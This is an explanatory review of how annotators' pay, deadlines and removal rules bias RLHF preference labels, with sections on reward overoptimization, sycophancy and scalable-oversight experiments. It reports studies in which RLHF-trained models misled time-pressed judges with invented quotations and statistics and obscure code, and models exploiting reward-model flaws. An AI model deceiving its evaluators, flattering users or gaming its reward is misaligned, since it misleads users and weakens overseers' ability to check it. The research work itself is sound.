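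If a fifth of labels come from annotators under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response, the overall rate of choosing it rises by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that this shift occurs even if the annotators' errors are independent. Correlated errors don't make the shift larger, but they make it harder to measure. In the paper's illustration, 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, and their labels provide only as much information as about 48 independent labels. Nobody has measured the real correlation among RLHF annotators.

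The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no evidence that the effect exists. The public evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderators and does not show that strain changed any preference labels.

The most direct prediction is that annotators favor unconditional comfort more as they see more distressing content. Only someone with a platform's records can test this. The hypothesis would look weaker if annotators' choices stayed stable during a session and over time, after allowing for changes in topics, instructions and models. A platform could also compare choices in the same way before and after it cuts pay or shortens deadlines.

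Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that outsiders test finished models on 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. A planned pilot would compare three training stages of Tulu 3, an open model. It could show whether comforting language increases mainly on distressing topics, but not why, because a company might have chosen that style deliberately. Tulu 3 also learned partly from preferences supplied by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, so its labels are a poor record of human annotators' moods.

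### How optimization enlarges a small bias

During reinforcement learning, developers usually penalize a language model for moving too far from its original behavior. If λ (lambda) is the strength of that penalty and r is a response's score, the ideal result of training is:

New probability ∝ old probability × exp(r/λ)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to." Because the score is in an exponent, a small advantage can have a large effect when the penalty is weak. If the model originally gave each response in the stress example half the time, the shift from 50% to 53% would raise the comforting response's share of the model's output to about 62% at λ = 0.25.

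The length example shows that optimization affects the two kinds of error differently. Suppose the original model gives better and worse responses equally often, and long and short ones equally often, and that quality is unrelated to length.

| Labels | Better responses, λ = 0.5 | Longer responses, λ = 0.5 | Better responses, λ = 0.25 | Longer responses, λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All careful | 94% | 50% | 99.6% | 50% |
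| 30% coin flips | 86% | 50% | 97% | 50% |
| 30% "choose the longer" | 89% | 83% | 98% | 96% |

Stronger optimization largely makes up for random labels. It also improves quality after shortcut labels, but nearly every response is then long, with no benefit to the user. Quality would suffer more if the model had to choose between a short, good response and a long, slightly worse one.

These figures assume that the reward model's only errors are the ones in the table. A real reward model has many others, and a language model under strong optimization tends to find responses that score well because of them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) named this problem and is still the standard reference. The paper used a "gold" reward model in place of people, because enough human labels would have cost too much. It trained a second reward model on the gold model's choices, then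 trained a language model to score well on the second one. The language model's score from the second reward model kept rising, but its score from the gold model rose at first and later fell. The problem was about as severe in larger language models.

Those labels didn't come from tired or hurried people, so better working conditions wouldn't eliminate overoptimization. But distorted labels add to the errors that a language model can exploit. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that later research found the same rise and fall in methods that use no separate reward model. The 2022 experiments also varied the number of labels but found no clear rule for how that number affects the results, so developers can't use them to calculate how many extra labels would offset careless ones.

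### Confidence, length and formatting

Attentive annotators can still share a bias. To study assertive tone, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models sound cautious or authoritative. Crowd workers judged 1,500 outputs, with separate groups rating overall quality, specific errors and tone. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

The crowd workers missed factual errors, and missed more of them when the text was assertive. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. The correlation between assertiveness and perceived quality was 0.68. In an earlier part of the study, workers had correctly marked down irrelevant decoy responses more than 97% of the time, so most were paying attention. A platform that used such decoys as gold questions would have passed these workers.

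Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a rival model, Command, at the same level of perceived quality. The models differed in too many ways to show that RLHF was responsible, and both are now outdated. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends the concern about confident answers to languages other than English.

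In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) traced similar biases from labels into reward models. They rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user or vagueness. They then compared four reward models' choices with people's, using 100 pairs per feature and three human judgments per pair.

The automated preferences conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4% of cases overall, and in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness. The five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices but −0.12 with people's. The reward models therefore favored features that people, on average, slightly disliked.

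The training labels may explain part of this. When only one of two responses used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one used jargon. A preference as slight as the one for jargon could come from a modest number of hurried annotators, but it could also reflect what annotators actually liked, or arise because experts both use jargon and give better answers. The study did not vary the labels, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. The reward models' preferences differed least from people's on lists, which suggests that much of the preference for lists was real.

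### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated or implied belief even when that belief is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that optimizing against a reward model increases sycophancy when agreeing responses are overrepresented among those with high scores. Under light optimization, sycophancy increases if agreeing responses score higher on average than responses that correct the user.

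They trace that average score gap to how often annotators chose an agreeing response over a correcting one. The score gap for each pair equals the log-odds of that choice rate, so a few strong preferences can outweigh many mild ones. Even if a majority of annotators prefer agreement on most pairs, the average score may therefore not favor agreement.

Careless labels can reverse the average preference even when the errors favor neither side. Suppose annotators compare ten responses that agree with the user against the same correction. Nine are only slightly wrong, and careful annotators prefer each of them to the correction 60% of the time. The tenth endorses something dangerous, and they prefer it only 1% of the time. The average log-odds of preferring agreement are −0.09, which favors correction. If 30% of labels are coin flips, the rates become 57% and 15.7%, and the average becomes +0.09,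 which favors agreement.

The coin flips weakened the one strong judgment much more than the nine mild ones, which changed the average without reversing any single comparison. Random errors can therefore make a model more sycophantic under light optimization, even though they favor neither side. Under strong optimization, this model would become sycophantic even with careful labels, because nine of the agreeing responses score higher than the correction.

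Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on public reward models, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

The researchers then had a language model generate several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of responses increased, agreement rose on the questions where the reward model favored it and fell on the others. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than it had been before that training. These tests strongly support the amplification account, but they began with finished reward models, so they did not measure how much of the bias came from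 annotators. For the annotators' contribution, Shapira and colleagues rely on earlier work by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness.

How a platform assigns tasks may also affect sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is worse when the same person writes a prompt and labels the responses, because that person may hold the false belief the prompt expresses. A platform could assign the labeling to someone else, but nobody seems to have tested whether this would help.

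### What more data and robust training can fix

Developers can reply that large datasets and noise-robust training already deal with bad labels. For independent coin flips, they are largely right. If a developer knows that a share ε of labels is randomly wrong, it can recover the careful rate from the recorded one:

Careful rate = (recorded rate − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

In the opening example, 30% of the labels are coin flips, so 15% of all labels are wrong, and the correction turns 71% back into 80%. Some robust training methods build a similar assumption into their loss function, the quantity that training is meant to reduce.

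When the errors come from a shortcut, the same correction can make the estimate worse. If 40% of labels follow "choose the longer" and the better response is shorter, its recorded rate is 48%. A developer who assumed that those 40% were coin flips would use ε = 0.2 and estimate 46.7%, which is further from the true 80%.

Filtering has a similar weakness. Gao and colleagues kept only the pairs with a large estimated difference in quality. This helped when errors were concentrated in pairs of similar quality, but not when they were spread evenly across pairs. A threshold that worked well removed more than half of the data, and the estimates came from the gold reward model, which a real developer would not have. They also tried two ways of making the model fit its training data less closely, but neither helped in general.

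*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that errors in real preference data tend to cluster on complex or ambiguous prompts, and calls learning from such data an open challenge. A filter that drops these prompts would also remove the difficult cases where careful judgments are most useful.

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, ran the broadest comparison of cleaning methods. They applied 13 methods to four preference datasets, trained a Llama 3 model on each cleaned dataset and scored its responses with a separate reward model. In their main test, only 22 of the 52 cleaned datasets produced a model that scored higher than one trained on the original data. The only method that helped on all four datasets was removing every label that conflicted with the predictions of most of a committee of six reward models.

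| Dataset | No cleaning | Removing labels the committee rejected | Reversing those labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

These are average reward scores, and their scales may not be comparable across datasets. Removing labels is clearly safer than reversing them here. But reward models determined which labels to remove, and another reward model scored the result. If all of them gave higher scores to long answers, removing annotators' votes for short ones would look like an improvement.

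Ordinary tests of a reward model have the same weakness, because developers usually check how well it predicts labels held back from training, and those labels often come from the same annotators. If 40% of labels follow the length shortcut in the dataset where the longer response is better half the time, a reward model that always picks the better response will match 68% of the held-back labels. One that always picks the longer response will match 70%, so the biased model will score higher.

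Developers can correct a known bias directly. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained their reward models on extra examples in which a padded, vague or flattering response was marked as worse. The models' average rate of disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because of improvements on vagueness and jargon. Disagreement fell by only 3.4 points on length, and it rose from 40.6% to 44.4% on sycophancy.

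Shapira and colleagues instead propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any response that agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing, but do not train a model with it. The penalty also requires software that can recognize agreement, which is difficult when a response only implies that the belief is true.

They also see their results as support for replacing some human feedback with written rules or AI supervision. That would avoid annotators' fatigue and deadlines, but not necessarily their biases. When Bharadwaj and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges, the models chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Newer models may do better, but a developer would need careful human judgments to find out.

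## Managed annotators as judges in scalable oversight

Developers most need human judgment when AI output is hardest to judge, as with a long program or an answer that draws on dozens of sources. Scalable oversight methods give the judge help from another AI system. The evidence on these methods comes mainly from experiments, in which researchers often hired judges from the same online marketplaces that supply crowd workers but set the pay and deadlines themselves. None of these experiments combined a platform's timers, piece rates and threats of removal.

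### What the judge does

In the critique method, a model lists possible flaws in an answer, and the judge reads the answer and the list before rating the answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but that the models also invent problems. A judge therefore has to check each alleged flaw, and needs time, a reason to do more than copy the list, and the freedom to reject a criticism that colleagues have accepted.

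Judges who read the same critique may also reach more similar verdicts. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a very small test in which four reviewers used the same AI critique of a scientific paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. Its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. An agreement filter would favor the reviewers who shared a critique, regardless of which group was right.

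In a debate, two copies of a model defend opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. This depends on the judge following the argument to the end. If one debater exposes the other's lie in the third round, a judge whose timer allows only one round won't see it. The judge also has to care which side is right and be free to choose the side that most people would reject.

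An AI rating assistant researches the question for the judge, who still gives the final rating. It may show only the evidence it found, or also its reasoning, verdict and confidence. The judge improves the result only by overruling the assistant when it is wrong. To do that, the judge needs time to look for contrary evidence and must not be penalized for rejecting the verdict of an assistant that is usually right. A judge paid per rating also earns less by taking the time to check.

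### Wrong answers that look right

The judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* had no such help. They had three minutes to check each answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which most people would need about 15 minutes just to read. Other judges had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it.

| Task | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF | All judgments that were wrong, before and after RLHF |
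|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward specific to the task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, with a general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models barely became more accurate, but judges approved their wrong answers far more often. After RLHF with the task-specific reward, the judges made more errors than they would have by guessing at random. The models now supported wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics that sounded authoritative. Their programs also became harder to read, so judges relied on a few simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

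The judges put slightly more effort into checking the programs written after RLHF, spending an average of 558 seconds on them, compared with 540 on those written before it, and running slightly more tests. Software that tracked time and activity would have classified the judges as diligent.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, cast doubt on how the researchers trained these models. They found that the code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and that the reward model never received the passages. A model trained this way has little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound right. When they restored the passages and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. They retested only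 one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study.

The judges did approve more wrong answers from the models they saw, but the experiment is now weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such models.

In a reply that appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who do not have time to check long articles. That reasoning fits a platform where annotators work under a short timer, though it may not save their claim about standard RLHF. When Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but withheld the text again, accuracy rose little above chance. That test also withheld text from the model being trained, so it does not isolate the effect of poorly informed judges.

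### Taking the assistant's word

For the main part of the experiment in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, annotators from Prolific read 200 excerpts from New York community conversations about the pandemic and decided which of 20 themes applied. Five people labeled each excerpt. Some annotators saw no suggestions. Others saw a language model's suggestions as text, with or without a note that they came from AI, or found the suggested labels already highlighted.

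Annotators who saw no suggestions from GPT-4 took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt, compared with 78 seconds for those shown suggestions as text and 66 seconds for those shown them as highlights. Some of the extra time may have gone to answering an added question about whether the suggestions were useful.

When annotators could not see GPT-4's suggestions, their majority choices matched only 40% of the labels it proposed. When they could, the figure was 81–87%. The number of excerpts labeled with the theme of basing vaccine decisions on data rose from 4 to 19. Annotators who saw the suggestions felt more confident and failed simple comprehension checks no more often. A platform would therefore have seen confident workers who agreed with one another and passed its tests. The study did not pay people to work faster, and it suggests that a different pay structure might lead annotators to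 approve suggestions more quickly.

Themes are partly a matter of interpretation, so this experiment can't show how often the suggestions made labels worse. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used a task with firmer answers. The Google DeepMind team asked people on Prolific whether sentences from Gemini's responses were accurate. A separate group trained in fact-checking had already labeled the 1,918 sentences. An AI fact-checker matched those labels 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for the average unassisted rater.

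The researchers then looked at the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. It was right on only 60.5% of them, while unassisted raters in a new round scored 67.3%. Nine other groups received different kinds of assistance, and only one did significantly better than the unassisted raters. That group saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, and scored 73.3%.

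Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, up from 71.3% without help. But when the AI was wrong, their odds of a correct rating fell by more than half, so the gains and losses roughly canceled out. The interface had warned these raters that the verdict might be wrong, so a warning label is probably not enough protection.

Raters were offered a bonus that would double their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right, but those who saw the AI's verdict still made errors by following it. On the sentences that the AI got wrong, the bonus raised unassisted raters' accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%. This suggests that a bonus can encourage people to judge more carefully without making them more willing to overrule an AI.

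Jain and colleagues paid raters by the hour and told them to put quality before quantity. The raters completed about 14 sentences an hour. At a hypothetical piece rate of $1 per sentence, they would have earned about $14 an hour, while someone who accepted each verdict after 30 seconds would have earned $120.

### Tests when nobody knows the answer

Scalable oversight is meant for work where nobody can reliably supply a right answer, so a platform has to draw its gold questions from easier items, which are also the ones the AI assistant usually handles best.

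In the DeepMind experiment, a rater who always accepted the AI's verdict would have scored 87.7% on gold questions drawn from the full set, compared with 75.1% for the average unassisted rater. On the 280 difficult sentences, that rater would have scored 60.5%, below the unassisted raters' 67.3%. A platform that removed the lowest scorers on gold questions from the full set would keep the rater who adds nothing to the AI's verdicts and might dismiss people whose judgment it needs. Raters who follow the assistant, like those who take other shortcuts, could also pass a self-consistency check.

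Agreement filters give annotators a further reason to go along with the assistant, because once most annotators accept its suggestions, anyone who overrules it also disagrees with the majority. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this pressure on panels of three AI judges. Judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time when the panel was free to disagree and 54% of the time when it had to reach a consensus. Accuracy fell from 49% to 44% during the consensus discussions. These judges were language models with no pay at stake, so the result is only suggestive about people.

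Developers could instead accept only the judgments that judges feel sure about. This worked well in Khan, Hughes and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). When the researchers discarded judgments with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and 94% of the answers to them were correct.

Pay can easily distort this measure. The people who judged programs in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* received $9 for a correct decision made with full confidence, $1 for a wrong one, and $2 for saying they were unsure. A judge with no idea whether a program worked could therefore expect $5 from claiming certainty. The researchers wanted to discourage undecided answers and warn against reading the confidence ratings as true probabilities.

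### How researchers treated their judges

Khan and colleagues ran the best-known test of debate with human judges. The debaters could read a story and quote from it, but the judges could not read it. Software verified the quotations. The judges answered 88% of questions correctly after reading a debate, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and possible answers, according to the review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024).

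Carro and colleagues gave neither side a hidden text. Judges chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development, such as US policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s, then read a three-round debate and chose again. Accuracy among the 92 judges rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. They started below the 50% expected from guessing because about half of them held a misconception about the topic. The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but with so few judges, the final 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing.

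Another 80 people questioned a single AI adviser that defended one of the statements. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, but their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%. If a platform's judges hear from only one adviser, their confidence may be a poor measure of whether it has helped them.

| Experiment | Judges | Time and pay |
|---|---|---|
| *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, questions | 35 of 45 recruits from Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students | 3 minutes per answer; $3 if correct, $1.50 if not |
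| *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, programs | 10 of 20 recruits, mainly students of computing or electronics | 10 minutes per program; $1 to $9 |
| Khan and colleagues | People with five weeks of practice rounds | No time limit; 47 questions each over four weeks |
| Carro and colleagues | 507 of about 690 recruits from Prolific | One debate or consultation each; averages of £10.40 to £19.63 an hour, depending on the experiment |
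| Jain and colleagues | Prolific raters screened for general competence | Hourly pay, usually for one to three hours |

The judges on Upwork used their full three minutes, so they earned the equivalent of $30 to $60 per hour of judging, two to four times the median in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey. But the experiment allowed them only three minutes for a 3,750-word passage, while one Gemini rater had 15 minutes to check a response of around 500 words.

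How judges are selected may matter more than either. The researchers who hired from Upwork dropped recruits who blindly agreed with the model, which they could detect only because they knew the right answers. Carro and colleagues excluded people who finished too quickly or failed an attention check. A platform that rewards speed may keep the kinds of judges these experiments removed.

Practice and fatigue could also change the results. A person who judges one debate for a study is fresh, while an annotator might judge dozens in a week. But a long-serving annotator could become much better at the task, and fear of losing an account may encourage annotators to try harder to avoid mistakes that a reviewer can recognize. Because these differences could raise or lower accuracy, researchers can't adjust laboratory results for platform conditions simply by assuming that annotators judge less accurately.

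If a paid judge secretly pastes a debate into a chatbot, the method changes because an AI judges the debate instead of a human. The interface for judging programs prevented copying, and its designers had already removed recruits who submitted answers in ChatGPT's style. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate helped only some AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. Both models are now old.

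### Whether help matters most to hurried judges

A good assistant may be most useful to someone in a hurry, because it can immediately show them a relevant sentence that can take ten minutes to find. Khan and colleagues' result supports this view. Debate made judges who couldn't open a story much more accurate, and those judges resemble ones who have no time to read it. But they could spend as long as they liked on the debate, and they knew that the quotations were real.

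Experiments with timed judges have been less encouraging. Carro and colleagues cite two by Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022), in which short debates did not help people answer hard questions about long texts. Those debates also had fewer rounds than later ones, so the time limit may not explain the failure. Among Carro and colleagues' own judges, those who began less confident seemed to gain slightly more from debate, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

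Every form of assistance in the DeepMind experiment also made raters slower, and search results alone slowed them most. The format with two opposing AI reports had twice as much text as the next-longest format. Raters who saw both reports scored 64.9%, no better than those without help, and may have ignored them. If a platform shortened its deadlines because annotators now had an assistant, they would have less time to do a longer task.

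The most useful form of help, quotations without a verdict, may still suit a short deadline because it saves the judge from searching for evidence and leaves the decision open. A verdict, by contrast, lets a hurried judge skip the evidence. Jain and colleagues varied the assistance but not the deadline. A direct test would give some judges three minutes and others fifteen, with and without quotations, and compare how much the quotations help at each deadline.

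### Fewer judges, better paid

Developers can buy human judgments only for the cases where an AI rater is less confident. Jain and colleagues kept the AI's ratings where its confidence was high and used a majority vote of human raters for the other 280 sentences. This raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the raters also saw search results and quotations. Because people judged only 15% of the sentences, a fixed budget would pay for nearly seven times as much human time on each one.

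The same project suggests that keeping experienced raters helps. In a later round, when the pool had more practice, unassisted raters scored 74.1% on the difficult sentences, up from 67.3%. That gain slightly exceeded the six points that quotations had added earlier, though some of it may reflect which raters came back rather than practice. By then the quotations no longer helped significantly, and showing raters everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. A platform loses this experience when it ends projects without warning. If it keeps its raters, it has to keep checking whether the AI assistant still helps them.

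A small group can also judge a debate by voting. When Carro and colleagues combined the separate judgments of three people who had read the same debate, the majority's accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or 65.3% when confident judges were given more weight. When people instead discussed the debate in a chat room, their confidence grew but their accuracy did not improve. Independent voting is therefore a better use of a small group's time than discussion, at least for questions like these.

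Higher pay and more voters can't help with errors that never reach a person. The DeepMind fact-checker made about 236 errors across the 1,918 sentences, and about 125 of them were on sentences where it was confident enough for its rating to stand without human review. The researchers also chose the confidence threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the benefit, so the benefit may be smaller on new material. A developer could find some of the confident errors by also sending judges a random sample of the sentences the fact-checker rated confidently. The judges would see mostly correct ratings and would need enough time and independence to notice the few that were wrong.

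## Changes to pay, checks and law that could improve the feedback

Platforms could eliminate many of the incentives to rush, guess or conform by changing how they pay, time and remove annotators. Support for these changes comes mainly from theory and from experiments with other crowd work, because no developer seems to have published a test of them on preference labels. New labor laws may require some of the changes anyway, and the use of AI feedback may reduce the number of annotators they affect.

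### Hourly pay and bonuses

In the earlier example of a $2 comparison, a careful annotator earned $10 an hour and one who always picked the longer response earned $40. If the platform pays everyone $20 an hour instead, annotators earn nothing extra by taking the shortcut. But a careful comparison takes 12 minutes, so it now costs the developer $4.

Whether that is a good deal depends on the commitment share, η. On close calls, a developer needs about 1/η² times as many labels to make up for random guesses, so the information in one careful label costs $2/η² under the piece rate, or $8 when η is 0.5. If hourly annotators judge every pair carefully, hourly pay is cheaper whenever η under the piece rate is below about 0.71. Its advantage is larger if the careless annotators share a shortcut, because extra labels don't correct the errors that shortcut causes.

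Hourly pay also lets annotators work slowly or stop trying. When Ho and colleagues guaranteed proofreaders their base payment, those without a bonus found fewer typos. A quality bonus can restore some of the incentive, but little evidence supports the common-sense advice to keep it modest. In the experiments by Ho and colleagues and the Google DeepMind team, the bonuses that worked were at least as large as the base pay, and a bonus worth a tenth of base pay had almost no effect.

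A large bonus also gives annotators more reason to game the check that determines it. Platforms could reduce this risk by paying large bonuses only for work where a reviewer can verify errors, such as code or factual claims, and no bonuses for agreeing with other annotators on matters of taste.

### Time limits and skipping

A platform could set a fair time limit by paying a few annotators to work without one and recording how long they need for each kind of pair. The average across all pairs would be a poor limit because, if half take 6 minutes and half take 18, a 12-minute limit cuts off every long pair. Allowing 18 minutes for the long pairs would cost another $2 each at $20 an hour.

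Existing time records are a poor substitute for this pilot, because some workers hide their overruns to protect their jobs. The platform would have to promise participants that slow work would not count against them. It would also need to repeat the measurements for new models, whose mistakes may take longer to find. The extra time would be wasted on tasks where more effort does not improve the results.

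Annotators also need a way to skip pairs they can't judge instead of guessing. But a fee for skipping is hard to combine with a piece rate. If a platform pays $0.50 for a skip that takes one minute, an annotator who skips everything earns $30 an hour, three times the $10 a careful colleague earns. The fee would have to stay below about $0.17 for skipping to pay less than careful work. Hourly pay avoids this problem, though some people will still skip hard pairs to save effort.

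The platform should ask why an annotator declined. "I lack the expertise" means the pair should go to a specialist, "both are equally good" is a useful judgment, and "I ran out of time" suggests the time limit is too short. In the earlier batch of 100 pairs, the annotator could not judge 30, so the developer would have to pay someone else for up to 30 more judgments. Annotators who accept those pairs may be overconfident rather than expert, so the developer should still check some of their labels.

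### Paid training and appeals

John, the British Outlier worker, did 12 hours of unpaid training for 36 hours of paid work. Paying him $15 an hour for the training would have added $180, or a third, to the cost of his labor. The benefit of paid training is uncertain, but unassisted raters in the DeepMind project improved by almost seven points in a later round, when the pool had more practice. A platform loses much of the money it spends on training if it then cancels the project.

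Training can also teach annotators to hide their opinions. Worked examples with approved answers make sense if the developer wants annotators to apply its own standard. If it wants to know what they think, training should explain the interface and what the question means without suggesting how to answer.

Appeals would help annotators whom software wrongly removes. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Nobody has published a comparable figure for annotators.

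An appeal could include a self-consistency check, in which the annotator judges some pairs a second time. In the earlier example, a careful dissenter gave the same answer on 95% of repeated pairs, and an annotator who guessed on 40% of pairs did so on 77%. If the check used 50 pairs and required 44 matching answers, the platform would wrongly reject about 1% of such dissenters and reinstate about 4% of such guessers. At 12 minutes per pair and $20 an hour, the check would cost $200 per appeal. Someone who always picks the longer response would pass, so a reviewer would also have to read some of the disputed pairs.

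### Keeping a record of working conditions

A developer could also store, with each preference label, the pay rule, time limit, vendor, the label's place in the annotator's session and any answer the same annotator gave when shown the pair again. The developer could then check whether annotators choose longer responses more often under short time limits or near the end of a session.

Storing the extra information would cost almost nothing, since at 200 bytes per label, a million labels would need only 200 megabytes. Privacy is a bigger concern, because a detailed work history can identify someone even without a name. The vendor could keep the names and give the developer only random codes. Managers might also use the records to score annotators, which is a reason to store the conditions the platform set rather than more keystrokes or screenshots.

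Timnit Gebru and colleagues' *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021), a widely used template for documenting data, already includes questions about who collected a dataset and how much they were paid. Developers of leading models disclose much less, and even the Foundation Model Transparency Index does not cover annotators' time limits, scoring or removal. Some public datasets describe how they filtered annotators, but none of those discussed earlier appears to record the pay rule or time limit for each label. Developers could at least publish aggregate figures that would reveal little about any individual, such as the share of labels collected under each pay rule and the percentage of annotators removed.

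Even complete records might be misleading, because platforms probably allow more time for harder tasks. Labels made under long time limits could therefore look worse than labels made under short ones. Only an experiment could separate the effect of the time limit from the difficulty of the task.

### A trial of pay and time limits

A vendor could randomly divide 400 annotators into four equal groups. Two groups would earn $20 an hour and two would earn $4 per comparison, which is the same hourly income for someone who takes 12 minutes per comparison. Within each pay scheme, one group would have a limit of 6 minutes per comparison and the other would have enough time to finish a careful reading in nine out of ten cases. Every group would label the same 10,000 pairs, divided so that each annotator judged 100 different pairs and saw ten of them again.

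The developer would then train a reward model on each group's labels, using the same starting model and settings. It would test all four models on another 1,000 pairs, each judged by three experts with no time limit. Labels held back from the original groups would be a poor test because they would reflect the same shortcuts as the training labels.

The test set should include many pairs in which the longer or more confident response is worse. If hurried annotators mostly guess, a reward model trained on their labels should give smaller score gaps but still rank most pairs correctly. If they share a shortcut, such as favoring longer responses, the model should do especially badly on pairs where the shortcut picks the worse response.

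If two reward models choose differently on 200 of the 1,000 test pairs, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 1.4 percentage points. The trial could reliably detect a gap of about four points, or about two points with 4,000 test pairs. These figures don't account for differences between annotators, so the developer should also retrain the models on data from random subsets of the annotators in each group.

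The annotators would cost roughly $154,000. Each group would cost $44,000, except the hourly one with the 6-minute limit, which would cost at most $22,000. The experts would add $100,000 if they earned $100 an hour and took 20 minutes per judgment. The total is well below the $500,000 that Lambert describes as a fairly small contract for preference data.

The trial would be unfair to workers randomly assigned worse conditions than they already had. Promising everyone a minimum income would protect them but weaken the incentive the trial is meant to study. A platform that already uses piece rates and short time limits could avoid both problems by giving randomly chosen workers hourly pay, longer limits or both, and leaving the others' conditions unchanged.

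### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), is the law most likely to change annotators' conditions. It covers companies that use automated systems to organize paid work, including entirely online work. Some of its protections apply to everyone who works through a platform, and others only to employees.

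| Requirement | Who benefits | Possible effect on annotation |
|---|---|---|
| The platform must disclose what it monitors and the main factors in automated decisions | All platform workers | Annotators learn whether speed or agreement affects their access to tasks |
| A human must decide whether to suspend or close an account | All platform workers | Software alone cannot remove a dissenter |
| The platform must give written reasons for a suspension by the day it takes effect, and answer a request for review within two weeks | All platform workers | Annotators can challenge a mistaken accusation |
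| Automated systems must not put "undue pressure" on workers | Employees only | Annotators could challenge very short time limits |

Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights* points out that the main rule on automated decisions in existing data protection law focuses on those that software makes alone. The directive's right to an explanation also covers decisions that software only supports, so a platform can't avoid explaining a score by having a manager approve it.

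The directive does not regulate the quality of labels. A platform could still remove a careful annotator for disagreeing with the majority, as long as a person made the decision and explained it. That person might approve every removal with little review. But if the written explanation gave disagreement as the reason, the annotator would at least know the rule and could argue that the task had no correct answer.

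Employees are also entitled to any national minimum wage. According to the directive's preamble, the EU's Court of Justice counts standby time as working time when it significantly restricts what else a person can do, so an annotator who has to watch a screen for the next batch might have a claim to pay for the wait.

The directive requires courts to presume that someone is an employee when the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. National definitions of employment still apply, and courts have disagreed about whether people who do small online tasks are employees. In 2020, Germany's Federal Labor Court ruled that a man who had completed 2,978 small jobs in 11 months, such as photographing shop displays, was an employee. The platform let him refuse any job, but its system of levels rewarded him for working continuously.

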